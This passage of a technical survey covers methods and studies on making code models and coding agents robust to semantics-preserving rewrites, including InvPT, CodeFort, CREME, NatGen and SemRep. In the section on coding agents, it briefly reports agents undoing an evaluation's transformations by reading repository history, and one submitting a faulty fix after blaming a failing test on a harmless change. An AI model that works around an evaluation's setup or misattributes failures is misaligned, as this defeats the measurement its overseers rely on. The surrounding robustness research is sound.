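|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| A | 3 | 7 |

Under InfoNCE, the only positive for program 0 is its partner, program 4. The other six programs are negatives, including program 3, which is another copy of A, and program 7, which is another variant of A. The loss therefore pushes program 0 away from two programs that do the same thing, which are called false negatives. Each of the four versions of A has two false negatives, so 8 of the 48 negative comparisons in this batch pair equivalent programs.

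InvPT prevents this by giving each function an identifier computed from the text of the original code. All variants of the function share that identifier. A table called the multi-positive mask then marks any two programs with the same identifier as a positive pair. Program 0 now has three positives (3, 4 and 7) and four negatives (1, 2, 5 and 6). Programs made from B and C still have one positive each.

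The loss for several positives comes from image recognition. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used it to pull together all pictures with the same label, such as all pictures of dogs. InvPT treats each function as a label of its own. The loss is

L_con = −(1/N) Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j/τ) ]

where z_i is the vector of program i, scaled to length 1, N is the number of programs in the batch (eight in the example), P(i) is the set of positives for program i, |P(i)| is their number, and the temperature τ is 0.1. If every program has just one positive, this is InfoNCE again.

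To see the difference, suppose the encoder has already learned that the four versions of A are equivalent. Program 0 has a similarity of 0.9 to programs 3, 4 and 7, and 0.1 to the rest. The exponentials are e⁹ ≈ 8,103 for each version of A and e¹ ≈ 2.7 for each of the others, so each version of A gets about a third of the total. The gradient with respect to each similarity is proportional to this share minus a target. InfoNCE sets the target to 1 for the partner and 0 for everything else, while the new loss sets it to 1/3 for each of the three positives. A positive result pushes two programs apart, and a negative one pulls them together:

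| Program | Share of the total | Under InfoNCE | With three positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (partner) | 0.333 | −0.667 | 0.000 |
| 3 (same function) | 0.333 | +0.333 | 0.000 |
| 7 (same function) | 0.333 | +0.333 | 0.000 |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 0.000 each | 0.000 | 0.000 |

InfoNCE would undo part of what the encoder has learned, but the new loss would not. The loss is about 1.10 (ln 3) in both cases, which is the lowest possible value with three positives because they must share the total probability.

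Khosla and colleagues also tried putting the inner sum inside the logarithm, which directs most of the pull to the positives that are already closest. In their image experiments, that version reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the version InvPT uses.

It is less clear how much the mask matters in InvPT. The paper says that false negatives are frequent because several operators are applied to each function, but that depends on how the batches are formed. If there are 400,000 functions with seven pairs each, and the pairs are drawn at random, only about one batch in 14 will contain two pairs from the same function. False negatives would be common if the batches group pairs by function, and the paper does describe showing easy and hard positives in the same batch. It does not compare its loss with ordinary InfoNCE, so no experiment settles the question.

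The full training loss adds MLM on the original code X and its variant X′:

L = ½ [ L_MLM(X) + L_MLM(X′) ] + L_con

Training takes about 20 hours on four H100 graphics processors, or 80 GPU-hours per encoder.

### How much robustness InvPT added

He et al. trained on Java and Python functions from CodeSearchNet. They then fine-tuned each encoder on POJ104 and on three other collections of contest solutions, each named after its language and number of problems. The table gives MAP@R for clone detection, first on original programs and then on transformed ones.

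| Encoder | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.3 / 51.2 | 83.7 / 62.2 | 56.2 / 25.6 | 85.5 / 56.0 |
| with ContraBERT | 82.2 / 49.6 | 85.6 / 63.4 | 57.7 / 27.1 | 89.6 / 62.8 |
| with InvPT | 82.4 / 59.3 | 85.6 / 70.6 | 57.8 / 31.4 | 88.8 / 62.0 |
| with both | 82.6 / 60.7 | 86.2 / 74.3 | 58.1 / 32.1 | 89.3 / 63.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 82.2 / 53.5 | 86.1 / 65.9 | 58.8 / 30.3 | 84.1 / 58.6 |
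| with ContraBERT | 83.5 / 53.8 | 86.0 / 66.0 | 59.2 / 29.1 | 90.8 / 64.2 |
| with InvPT | 84.4 / 62.3 | 86.7 / 73.9 | 59.2 / 33.7 | 90.7 / 67.3 |
| with both | 84.5 / 62.2 | 86.3 / 74.6 | 59.2 / 33.1 | 91.3 / 68.6 |
| CodeSage | 72.4 / 25.9 | 61.1 / 25.9 | 51.5 / 21.3 | 78.2 / 52.9 |

InvPT raised the transformed score in all 16 comparisons, by a median of 8.1 points. It raised the original score in 15 of them and lowered it by 0.3 points in the other. These scores were measured after ordinary fine-tuning, so the gains lasted through a stage that removed almost all of CLAW's lead over ContraCode.

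The encoders remain fragile, though. InvPT recovered a median of 29.6% of the points that the original encoder had lost to the transformations. This figure overstates the gain in robustness, because part of it comes from better clone detection in general. CodeBERT, for example, gained 8.1 points on transformed Java programs but also 5.2 on the original ones. Across the 16 comparisons, the gap between original and transformed scores narrowed by a median of only 4.4 points.

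The gains were smaller for classification, where the model names the problem a program solves. On original programs, accuracy was already between 89% and 99%, and InvPT changed it by less than half a point. On transformed programs, InvPT raised accuracy by a median of 3.6 points, or 8.7% of the accuracy lost to the transformations. The largest gain, 19.2 points for CodeBERT on Python, is an outlier, and the next largest is 10.7. Even with InvPT, all four encoders fell from about 99% accuracy on original POJ104 programs to about 53% on transformed ones.

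### ContraBERT and CodeSage in the same test

The table also provides an outside test of ContraBERT, which had trained on only one of the six rewrites, variable renaming. Its scores on transformed programs differed from those of its base encoders by −1.5 to +6.8 points. Both large gains were on POJ104, where it also improved a lot on original programs. On the other three collections, all six changes were at most 1.5 points in either direction, and two were losses.

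This is a poor result for a method that had raised accuracy under renaming from about 40% to 65%. The unfamiliar loops and conditions may have cancelled the benefit. Liu and colleagues tested their encoders without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may instead have removed it. Testing the fine-tuned encoders on renaming alone would separate the two explanations. For classification, the changes ranged from −1.7 to +9.4 points.

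CodeSage, an encoder from *Code Representation Learning at Scale* (2024), did even worse. It has 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as CodeBERT, and its pretraining ended with a contrastive stage that used deliberately difficult positive and negative pairs. On Java, its score fell from 72.4 on original programs to 25.9 on transformed ones, a loss of 46.5 points, while CodeBERT lost 26.1. So neither a larger encoder nor contrastive training by itself guarantees robustness to these rewrites. However, CodeSage also scored below CodeBERT on the original programs in all four collections, so the fine-tuning settings may have suited it badly.

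Much newer encoders are not invariant either. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite short programs in five ways and kept the variants that passed 100 tests. In all 14 models, a program's vector moved further when more of the code changed.

### From Java and Python to C++

InvPT also made the encoders more robust in C and C++, although its further pretraining included neither language. On C++1400, scores on transformed programs rose by 3.4 to 5.8 points for clone detection and by 1.1 to 3.8 points for classification. Fine-tuning did include C++ programs, but only in their original form.

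According to He and colleagues, the base encoders' original pretraining included C and C++. Liu and colleagues, however, write that CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were pretrained on six languages that include neither. If Liu and colleagues are right, the robustness carried over to a language that the encoders were trained on only during fine-tuning.

The transfer was partial. For clone detection, InvPT recovered 12% to 19% of the loss on C++1400, compared with 28% to 34% on Java250. On Python800 it recovered 39% to 49%, but only three of the six rewrites apply there.

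He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the transfer. The operators apply to structures that many languages share, and Java, Python and C++ have many keywords and symbols in common. Java and C++ are especially close. For example, `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` is valid in both, so an encoder that has learned to ignore the form of Java loops has already been trained on nearly the same text as C++ loops. A language such as Haskell, which has no such loops, would be a harder test.

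An encoder can also be robust in several languages without placing equivalent programs from different languages close together. For InvPT, He and colleagues don't claim this ability. Sun and colleagues tested it in other encoders and found that UniXcoder, from 2022, had a solution in another language among its first ten results in only 12.6% of searches, while the best newer models did so in more than 98%.

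### What the contrastive loss contributes

He and colleagues call contrastive learning the main source of the gains. To test this, they trained CodeBERT with InvPT's MLM on original and transformed code but without the contrastive loss. The table shows the gain over plain CodeBERT on transformed programs in clone detection:

| Training | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
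| MLM only | 5.0 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Full InvPT | 8.1 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

The contrastive loss adds 2.3 to 4.5 points, more than any other component in the ablation. But MLM alone accounts for more than half of the gain on Java and Python, about half on C++1400 and a quarter on POJ104, so the claim that contrastive learning is the main source of the gain holds only for POJ104.

It is also unclear why MLM helps. The encoder may learn from the transformed code, for example by getting used to random variable names, or it may simply benefit from more training on Java and Python functions. Continuing MLM on the original code alone would distinguish between these explanations, but He and colleagues did not include such a run.

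This is compatible with ContraCode's experiments, in which MLM on transformed code gave almost no protection against an adversary. Those encoders were not fine-tuned, and MLM alone may help against a fixed set of rewrites but still leave weaknesses that an adversary can find.

The other parts of the recipe mattered less. Removing self-contrast changed the scores on transformed programs by −1.4 to +0.4 points. Adding natural-language descriptions raised two scores by 2.1 points each and lowered the other two by less than a point. This suggests that an encoder can learn most of this robustness without comments, which greatly increases the amount of code available for training.

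### How far the results can be trusted

Every InvPT result comes from a single run, so He and colleagues advise caution about differences of a point or less. The two papers both report clone detection on the original POJ104 programs, and their scores for the same four encoders differ by 0.7 to 1.2 points, which gives a rough idea of the variation. Most of InvPT's gains in clone detection on transformed programs are far larger than these differences, but many of its gains on original programs are not.

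The transformed programs contain only the six rewrites used in training, with no inserted dead code or reordered statements. That limit may matter, since ContraBERT's encoders became more fragile to variable renaming when it was left out of training. All the test programs are also contest solutions, which are shorter and simpler than most industrial code.

He and colleagues did not compare InvPT with plain data augmentation, which would apply the same six rewrites to the fine-tuning data. Augmentation needs no further pretraining and might recover as much of the lost performance on a single task. If so, InvPT would justify its 80 GPU-hours mainly for someone who wants to reuse one encoder for many tasks, or whose labelled programs are in a language with no transformation tool.

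## Fine-tuning code generation models on perturbed inputs

Unlike the encoders in the last section, a model that writes code should be equivariant to renaming, so its output must use the new names. It should still ignore other changes, such as a typo in a comment.

The input also differs, because a prompt for code generation usually mixes prose with partial code. It might contain a function's first line, a description of the task (the docstring) and perhaps half of the solution. Researchers therefore test rewording and typing errors as well as program transformations, and call all of these perturbations.

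Researchers can run generated code against tests, which makes correctness easier to judge here than for most tasks in the earlier sections. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves with one answer. Tests accept any working program, so a model may respond to a renamed variable with a different algorithm and still count as robust. If the model uses the variable's old name, the program crashes and fails the tests.

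### CodeFort's two kinds of perturbation

*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups perturbations by the requirements they place on the output. Let x be a prompt, y a correct completion and T a perturbation.

- T is context-free if T(x) followed by the original y is still a correct program. Typing errors in a docstring and inserted dead code belong here.
- T is context-sensitive if T(x) needs the changed completion T(y), and the original y no longer works. Renaming a variable is the main example.

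They fine-tuned CodeGen, an older family of open models, in versions with 350 million, two billion and six billion parameters. These models learn by causal language modelling, predicting each token from the ones before it. This method suits equivariance well because nobody has to write new labels. When a tool renames `total` to `uq` throughout a training program, the token that the model has to predict after `return` also becomes `uq`.

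Dead code causes the opposite problem. A model trained to predict every token of a perturbed program also learns to write dead code and typing errors. CodeFort deals with this by keeping track of what each perturbation changed:

1. For a quarter of the training programs, a tool makes a perturbed copy with up to two random perturbations. It marks every token as unchanged, changed by a context-free perturbation or changed by a context-sensitive one.
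2. The copy joins the original in the same training batch. Zhang and colleagues call this batch augmentation, as opposed to data augmentation, in which the copy replaces the original.
3. The loss skips tokens that a context-free perturbation introduced. The model reads them but doesn't learn to write them.
4. An extra loss brings the model's predictions on the copy closer to its predictions on the original.
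5. Another loss hides 10% of the variable and function names from the model and penalises it if its predictions change.

Here is a copy of the even-number function `f` with a renamed variable and dead code:

```python
def f(nums):
    uq = 0
    if False:
        uq = 99
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            uq += n
    return uq
```

The model gets no training signal for writing the two lines of dead code. It does learn to write `uq` in the other places, including the last line. The loss in step 3 is

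L(x, m) = −Σ_{i: m_i ≠ F} log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where x_i is the i-th token of the program, m_i its mark, F the mark for context-free changes and p the model's probability.

Step 4 adapts a method from image classification called adversarial logit pairing. A classifier makes one prediction per image, so the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy are easy to pair. A code model makes a prediction for every token, and perturbations can add or remove tokens, so CodeFort compares only the predictions for unchanged tokens. For example, after `total +=` in the original and `uq +=` in the copy, the model should give the same probabilities for the next token, which is `n` in both. CodeFort doesn't compare the predictions after `return`, because the correct next tokens differ.

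This pairing involves no adversary, despite its name. Zhang and colleagues ruled out adversarial training because it would take too much computation, estimating that one known attack would need at least 4,096 runs of the model for each training example. That estimate doesn't apply to every attack, since the gradient method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues scores all replacement words in a single backward pass.

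### Contrastive losses for a model that writes

Zhang and colleagues also tried three contrastive losses. The sequence-level loss averages the model's vectors over all tokens of a program and applies InfoNCE, the loss that ContraCode uses, with the original and its copy as the positive pair. The token-level loss uses the vectors at the same unchanged token in both versions as the positive pair and the vectors at other tokens as negatives. The name-level loss uses all vectors for one variable or function in a program as positives and those for different names as negatives.

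The table shows what the main components contributed in the smallest model. The scores are pass rates in percent, averaged over four classes of perturbation. The robust score uses each problem's worst result over ten variants of every kind of perturbation in the class. Except for the full method, the rows with masking change only how training handles context-free perturbations.

| Training | Standard | Robust |
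|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary, with sequence-level contrastive loss | 23.8 | 7.8 |
| Data augmentation | 24.1 | 10.6 |
| Batch augmentation with masking | 24.9 | 11.0 |
| The same, with matched predictions | 24.7 | 11.5 |
| The same, with sequence-level contrastive loss too | 24.6 | 11.5 |
| Matched predictions and token-level contrastive loss | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Full CodeFort | 24.7 | 12.5 |

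The sequence-level loss had almost no effect, although similar losses had made encoders more robust. This is probably because clone detection compares the vectors that the loss trains, whereas a generation model is evaluated on the next token it predicts. The model can bring the average vectors of two sequences closer together without making its individual predictions more reliable.

The token-level loss lowered both scores. It may conflict with equivariance because it pulls together the vectors at `return` in the two versions of `f`, even though the model must write `total` next in one and `uq` in the other. The name-level loss raised the robust score by 0.1 points in one setting and lowered it by 0.1 in another. The full method uses none of the three losses.

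### Results by class of perturbation

Both the training perturbations and the test come from ReCode, a benchmark with four classes of perturbation. Two of them change the docstring or the function's name. The other two change the syntax or the formatting of code, so for these the prompt also contains the first half of the correct solution. Standard pass rates are higher on these longer prompts because less remains to be written. The test covers 1,138 short Python problems from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. These are the results for the six-billion-parameter model, with the standard pass rate first and the robust one second:

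| Training | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 / 12.8 | 36.0 / 14.4 | 52.7 / 2.2 | 52.7 / 25.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.1 / 20.2 | 40.1 / 22.2 | 54.9 / 2.6 | 54.9 / 35.8 |
| Data augmentation | 37.6 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 21.9 | 53.0 / 27.7 | 53.0 / 42.2 |
| CodeFort | 37.9 / 23.1 | 37.9 / 22.5 | 53.2 / 27.7 | 53.2 / 44.9 |

CodeFort raised the robust pass rate, averaged over the three model sizes, from 14.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 21.7%. Plain data augmentation reached 20.5%, so it accounts for more than four fifths of the gain. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CodeFort lowered the standard pass rate by 1.7 points for the largest model and 1.3 for the middle one, and raised it by 1.0 for the smallest.

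The largest gain is in syntax, where the robust pass rate of the six-billion-parameter model rose from 2.6% to 27.7%. This sounds like a broad improvement in handling equivalent programs, but the results for single kinds of rewrite show otherwise:

| Rewrite | Ordinary fine-tuning | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| Inserted dead code | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Exchanging for-loops and while-loops | 50.4 | 50.8 |
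| Swapping operands | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Renaming a variable, name suggested by CodeBERT | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| Renaming a variable, placeholder name | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Renaming a variable, random name | 37.1 | 36.0 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from dead code. In one example, the correct solution checks whether all numbers in a list are different and then returns `True`. ReCode inserts `if False: return True` right after the check. The model with ordinary fine-tuning continues as if the inserted line were the real answer, adding `return False`, so the function never returns `True`. The CodeFort model adds the missing `return True`.

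Training did not help with renaming, the rewrite that calls for equivariance. The model still loses 17 points when names are random, so there was plenty of room to improve. Ordinary code may already teach the model most of what it can learn about names from this kind of training, because every program uses its own names and the model has to copy them from the context. The kind of dead code ReCode inserts is rare in real programs, so training on even a few examples could make a big difference.

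Zhang and colleagues report no test on perturbations left out of training. Since the same tool inserted the dead code in both training and testing, the model may only have learned to recognise that tool's patterns. The closest result to a held-out test comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which used no perturbed programs. It raised the largest model's robust pass rate by 7 to 10 points for docstring, function name and formatting perturbations, but by only 0.4 points for syntax perturbations.

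Models other than CodeGen are also sensitive to changes in docstrings. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports similar tests in Java, C++ and JavaScript, scoring each problem by the worst of five variants. Changes to the docstring lowered the pass rate of Magicoder-7B, a later open model, from 65% to 45% in Java and from 53% to 33% in JavaScript.

### Fine-tuning on perturbed prose

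*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* has the largest comparison of training sets. It tests fine-tuning on perturbed task descriptions but does not change programs, variable names or function names. Its results therefore do not directly apply to semantics-preserving transformations, but they show how much robustness ordinary fine-tuning can provide.

The study has six base models with one to seven billion parameters, two of which are the same CodeLlama model at different numerical precision. The researchers fine-tuned each on 33 versions of a set of about 30,000 programming instructions and answers, which makes 198 tuned models. One version is unperturbed. The others vary in the kind of perturbation, the share of perturbed examples and the size of the set. There are nine kinds of perturbation in three levels:

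- characters: typing errors, swapped letters and changed capitals
- words: inserted synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings
- sentences: translation into another language and back, and a change to the past or future tense

The main measure is relative degradation, the share of the standard pass rate that a model loses on perturbed prompts:

relative degradation = (standard pass@1 − perturbed pass@1) / standard pass@1

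A model that solves 40% of the original tasks and 30% of the perturbed ones has a relative degradation of 25%. These are the averages over the six models on HumanEval, with all kinds of perturbation mixed:

| Measure | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pass@1 | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Perturbed pass@1 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Relative degradation | 78.2 | 12.8 | 8.2 |

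Degradation fell by 70 points, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 65 of them, although it included no deliberately perturbed prompts. Training on perturbed prompts removed another 4.6 points, but much of that comes from a lower pass rate on standard prompts, which fell by 1.0 point while the perturbed pass rate rose by only 0.5. According to the study, such training usually lowers pass@1 by 1% to 3%.

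The benefit also depends on the model. For CodeLlama at full precision, fine-tuning on perturbed inputs raised pass@1 on perturbed prompts from 25.4% to 29.3%. For DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, it lowered that score from 45.2% to 42.4% and increased relative degradation from 12.2% to 15.2%.

The base models' results are suspiciously bad. StarCoderBase-1B lost 78% of its standard pass rate under sentence-level changes. In the CodeFort experiments, the ordinarily fine-tuned six-billion-parameter model lost less than a point when the docstring changed tense, even on the worst of ten variants, and about a point when the docstring was translated into another language and back. The models differ, but something other than the wording, such as the format of the perturbed prompts, may have hurt the base models' results. If so, ordinary fine-tuning mostly fixed that problem, and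 the fall in the loss from 78.2% is weak evidence about robustness to rewording.

Equivalence is also harder to guarantee in prose than in code. One of the study's original tasks is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. In the perturbed version, the task is to check whether "any two numbers are closer together" than the threshold, which could also mean that every pair has to be. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be reasonable answers to a prompt whose meaning the perturbation changed.

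The researchers recommend perturbing 50% to 70% of the training examples. Below 30% the models gained less robustness, and at 90% or more they lost more accuracy. Doubling the training set to about 60,000 examples reduced degradation further for four of the six models, but tripling it generally brought no additional benefit.

### Training on one level and testing on another

For StarCoderBase-1B, the study also tested models on levels of perturbation that were absent from their training. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval.

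| Training | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Six of these scores belong to models trained on one level and tested on another. Four are lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and on average they are 1.2 points lower. Relative degradation looks better, falling in four of the six cases. After training on word changes, for example, the model loses only 1.8% of its standard pass rate to sentence changes, compared with 11.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it solves 16.8% of the sentence-changed tasks, compared with 18.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The degradation is small because the model also became worse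 at the original tasks.

Risse and Böhme found much the same for vulnerability detectors. Variety helps here too, though only slightly. The model trained on all three levels scores 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than the ordinary one at each level. With 161 tasks and one small model, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Changed capitals are a partial exception. They hurt the ordinarily fine-tuned model more than typing errors or swapped letters did. Training on typing errors raised the model's score on changed capitals from 14.8% to 16.0%, and training on swapped letters raised it to 16.3%. The three perturbations are similar in that they all disturb the spelling of individual words.

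### Editing a single layer

Fine-tuning changes a model much more than may be necessary. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, introduce CREME, which uses just one original prompt and one perturbed version of it. CREME runs the model on the perturbed prompt many times, each time replacing the vectors in one layer with those from the original prompt. The layer where this restores the most correct answers is the one to edit. CREME then adjusts one weight matrix in that layer to minimise

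‖h_pert − h_orig‖² + λ ‖h_new − h_orig‖²

averaged over tokens, where h_orig contains the layer's vectors for the original prompt before the edit, h_pert those for the perturbed prompt and h_new those for the original prompt after the edit. The first term makes the model treat the perturbed prompt like the original. The second keeps its behaviour on the original unchanged, and λ sets the balance.

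On CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CREME increased pass@1 on perturbed prompts by a relative 63%, while the score on original prompts stayed within 1%. A single edit restored up to 30% of the accuracy within the same category of perturbation, which shows some generalisation to new prompts but not to new kinds of perturbation. Like the study of 198 models, CREME deals with perturbed prose. Its first term requires invariance, so it would need changes to handle renamed variables.

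### How much fragility coding agents still have

Programmers increasingly use language models as agents. A program called a scaffold lets the model search a repository, edit files and run tests over many turns, so a misleading name or a piece of dead code need not lead to a wrong answer. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, measured how much such changes still reduce agents' performance. They trained no models, but their results indicate how much training could improve agents' robustness.

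The experiment used 54 tasks from two benchmarks of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 transformed versions. Each version combines three of 14 transformations, which include renaming, rewriting loops and adding dead code, and targets about 7% of the lines. Some of the dead code is a decoy that contains words from the issue description. The repeated runs on the original repository are necessary because an agent can solve a task once and fail the next time even if nothing has changed.

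The models were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken by stronger ones. Each ran in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has many tools and can hand parts of a task to other agents. These are the averages over the four models:

| Scaffold and benchmark | Solved on original code | Decline on transformed code, in points |
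|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.2% | 1.7 |
| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 |

The average decline was about two points. Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Six of the declines were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The largest was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. A model's robustness in one scaffold poorly predicts its robustness in another. In OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, Opus declined the least of the four models. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent but 5.2 in OpenCode.

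Transforming the code also raised the cost of the Verified tasks that agents solved, in all eight combinations and by up to 23%. Some failures were specific to agents. Opus searched a repository for a word from the issue and found decoys. Kimi noticed a failing test, blamed it on a harmless transformation and submitted a faulty fix. Other agents recognised the code as obfuscated, found the change in the repository's history and undid it. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of files with decoys partly to prevent this.

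*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* evaluates Claude Code and Codex on 25 repository tasks with renamed identifiers, restructured control flow and reordered methods. The agents appeared more robust than standalone models.

Mahmud and colleagues chose variants at random, so an adversary that searched for harmful ones would do more damage than these figures show. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* reports that agents that look for vulnerabilities are still surprisingly easy to mislead with rewrites modelled on real code changes.

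For everyday software repair, however, perturbed training can improve results only slightly. Even if it removed the whole two-point decline, losing one or two points of standard accuracy, as the larger CodeGen models did, would cancel much of the benefit. It would be more worthwhile where someone deliberately disguises the code, or if it also reduced the extra cost of working on unfamiliar code.

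## Teaching models to write and judge equivalent programs

In the methods described so far, a tool makes the variants and the model learns to ignore the differences between them. A model can also learn to write variants itself, or to judge whether two programs are equivalent. Both tasks require it to work out which differences change what a program does.

An early example is *NatGen*, in which Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) pretrained a model to undo transformations. They made ordinary code unnatural by exchanging loops, inserting dead code, swapping the branches of if-statements, swapping operands, adding confusing constructs or renaming variables to `var_1` and the like. The model then had to write the original program. Training solves

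min_θ Σ_i CE(M_θ(φ(c_i)), c_i)

where c_i is a program, φ a randomly chosen transformation, M_θ the model and CE the penalty for giving the original tokens a low probability. The target is the same for every variant of a program, so the model learns to be a normaliser. Unlike one that numbers the variables, it tries to restore meaningful names, but it offers no guarantee.

When given new functions rewritten only in the six ways used in training, NatGen restored the exact original 70% of the time. The rate was 99% for inserted dead code and 40% for renamed variables. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the high rate for dead code to their formulaic way of inserting it. On ordinary tasks, NatGen improved slightly on CodeT5, the model it started from. For example, 67.3% of its translations from C# to Java were exactly correct, compared with 66.0% of CodeT5's. The advantage was larger when there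 were few labelled examples.

### An equivalent program as an intermediate step

*SemRep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do the reverse, turning an ordinary program into a variant. The aim is to improve code editing, where a model must carry out an instruction without breaking the rest of the program. The model first writes a program that behaves like the original, then edits that program.

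In one SemRep example, a function sends a prompt to several language models in turn and returns the answers in the same order. The instruction is to run the requests in parallel. A model that edited the function directly used a library call that returns answers as they arrive, so the answers no longer matched the list of models. SemRep first moved the code for a single request into a helper function, without changing the program's behaviour. It then used a call that keeps the order to run the helper in parallel.

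Training has two stages, both using reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards are

R₁ = 1.3·[compiles] + 0.5·[same results as the original on the tests]

R₂ = 1.0·[compiles] + 0.3·[same results as the original on the tests] + 0.1·[passes the tests for the requested change]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the editing tasks, Li and colleagues sort the available tests by running the original program. Tests that it passes check the existing behaviour, and tests that it fails check the requested change.

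The first reward has no term for how much a variant differs from the original. Li and colleagues reject exact copies, but a model can get the full reward by adding a comment or renaming a variable. They allow this deliberately because they think such small changes may also help the model understand code. They write that it remains an open question which transformations help most.

When the trained model is in use, it generates 16 variants, keeps one that passes the tests, and generates 16 edits of it.

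### Gains in editing and optimisation

The main experiments use QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The baseline is the same model trained only on the second stage, for as many steps as SemRep's two stages combined. EditBench contains edits that developers requested in real projects. In KernelBench, the model must write faster versions of neural network code for graphics processors.

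| Version | EditBench, solved at first try | EditBench, solved within 16 tries | KernelBench, tries with a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.7% | 55.6% | 12.6% |
| Writes a variant first, without stage 1 | 56.5% | 62.0% | 15.2% |
| Stage 1, but edits directly | 55.6% | 63.0% | 25.8% |
| Full SemRep | 57.4% | 66.7% | 37.6% |

On EditBench, SemRep's first-try success rate is 3.7 points higher than the baseline's, a relative gain of 6.9%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 tasks, so the gain is four tasks in a single run. Asking the model to write a variant first, without training it to do so, accounts for three of the four. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the full method solved ten more tasks than the baseline.

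The evidence for the training is stronger on KernelBench, where the first stage alone doubled the share of attempts that produced a correct program. Without that training, asking the model for a variant first lowered the number of tasks solved at least once from 74 to 59 out of 100, probably because many of the variants were faulty. The full method solved 93. Its best programs ran 2.87 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 1.33 times for the baseline, but the average speedup over all attempts rose only from 1.00 to 1.21.

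### SemRep on perturbed inputs

Li and colleagues also perturbed the EditBench inputs by rewording docstrings, changing the formatting and applying NatGen's rewrites. They measured the share of tasks solved and also consistency, the share of tasks whose test results stayed the same.

| Model | Original inputs | Perturbed inputs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
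| Baseline | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

SemRep lost 3.7 points when inputs were perturbed, as much as the untrained model and slightly more than the baseline. Its higher score on perturbed inputs therefore reflects its higher score on the original ones. However, its consistency was 13.9 points higher than the baseline's. The paper's abstract reports a 6.7% robustness advantage over the baseline, but this figure matches the ratio of SemRep's consistency to o4-mini's.

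Some of the inconsistency is probably due to chance. Mahmud and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency with repeated runs on unchanged inputs, but the SemRep comparison has no such runs.

It is also unclear whether the test used held-out transformations. SemRep never trained on perturbed inputs, but it wrote its own variants, and its instructions suggested restructuring the code and renaming variables, which NatGen's rewrites also do. Without a record of what the model wrote, or separate scores for each kind of perturbation, the result can't show how far the consistency extends beyond familiar rewrites.

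### What passing the tests guarantees

SemRep counts two programs as equivalent if they give the same results on a set of tests. This is a weak guarantee. Suppose that the only test for the even-number function `f` is the list 1, 2, 3, 4. This version passes:

```python
def f(nums):
    return sum(n for n in set(nums) if n % 2 == 0)
```

But `set` removes duplicates, so the list `[2, 2]` gives 2 instead of 4. The model would receive the full reward for a program with a bug. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tests with low coverage can teach the model to preserve only part of a program's behaviour.

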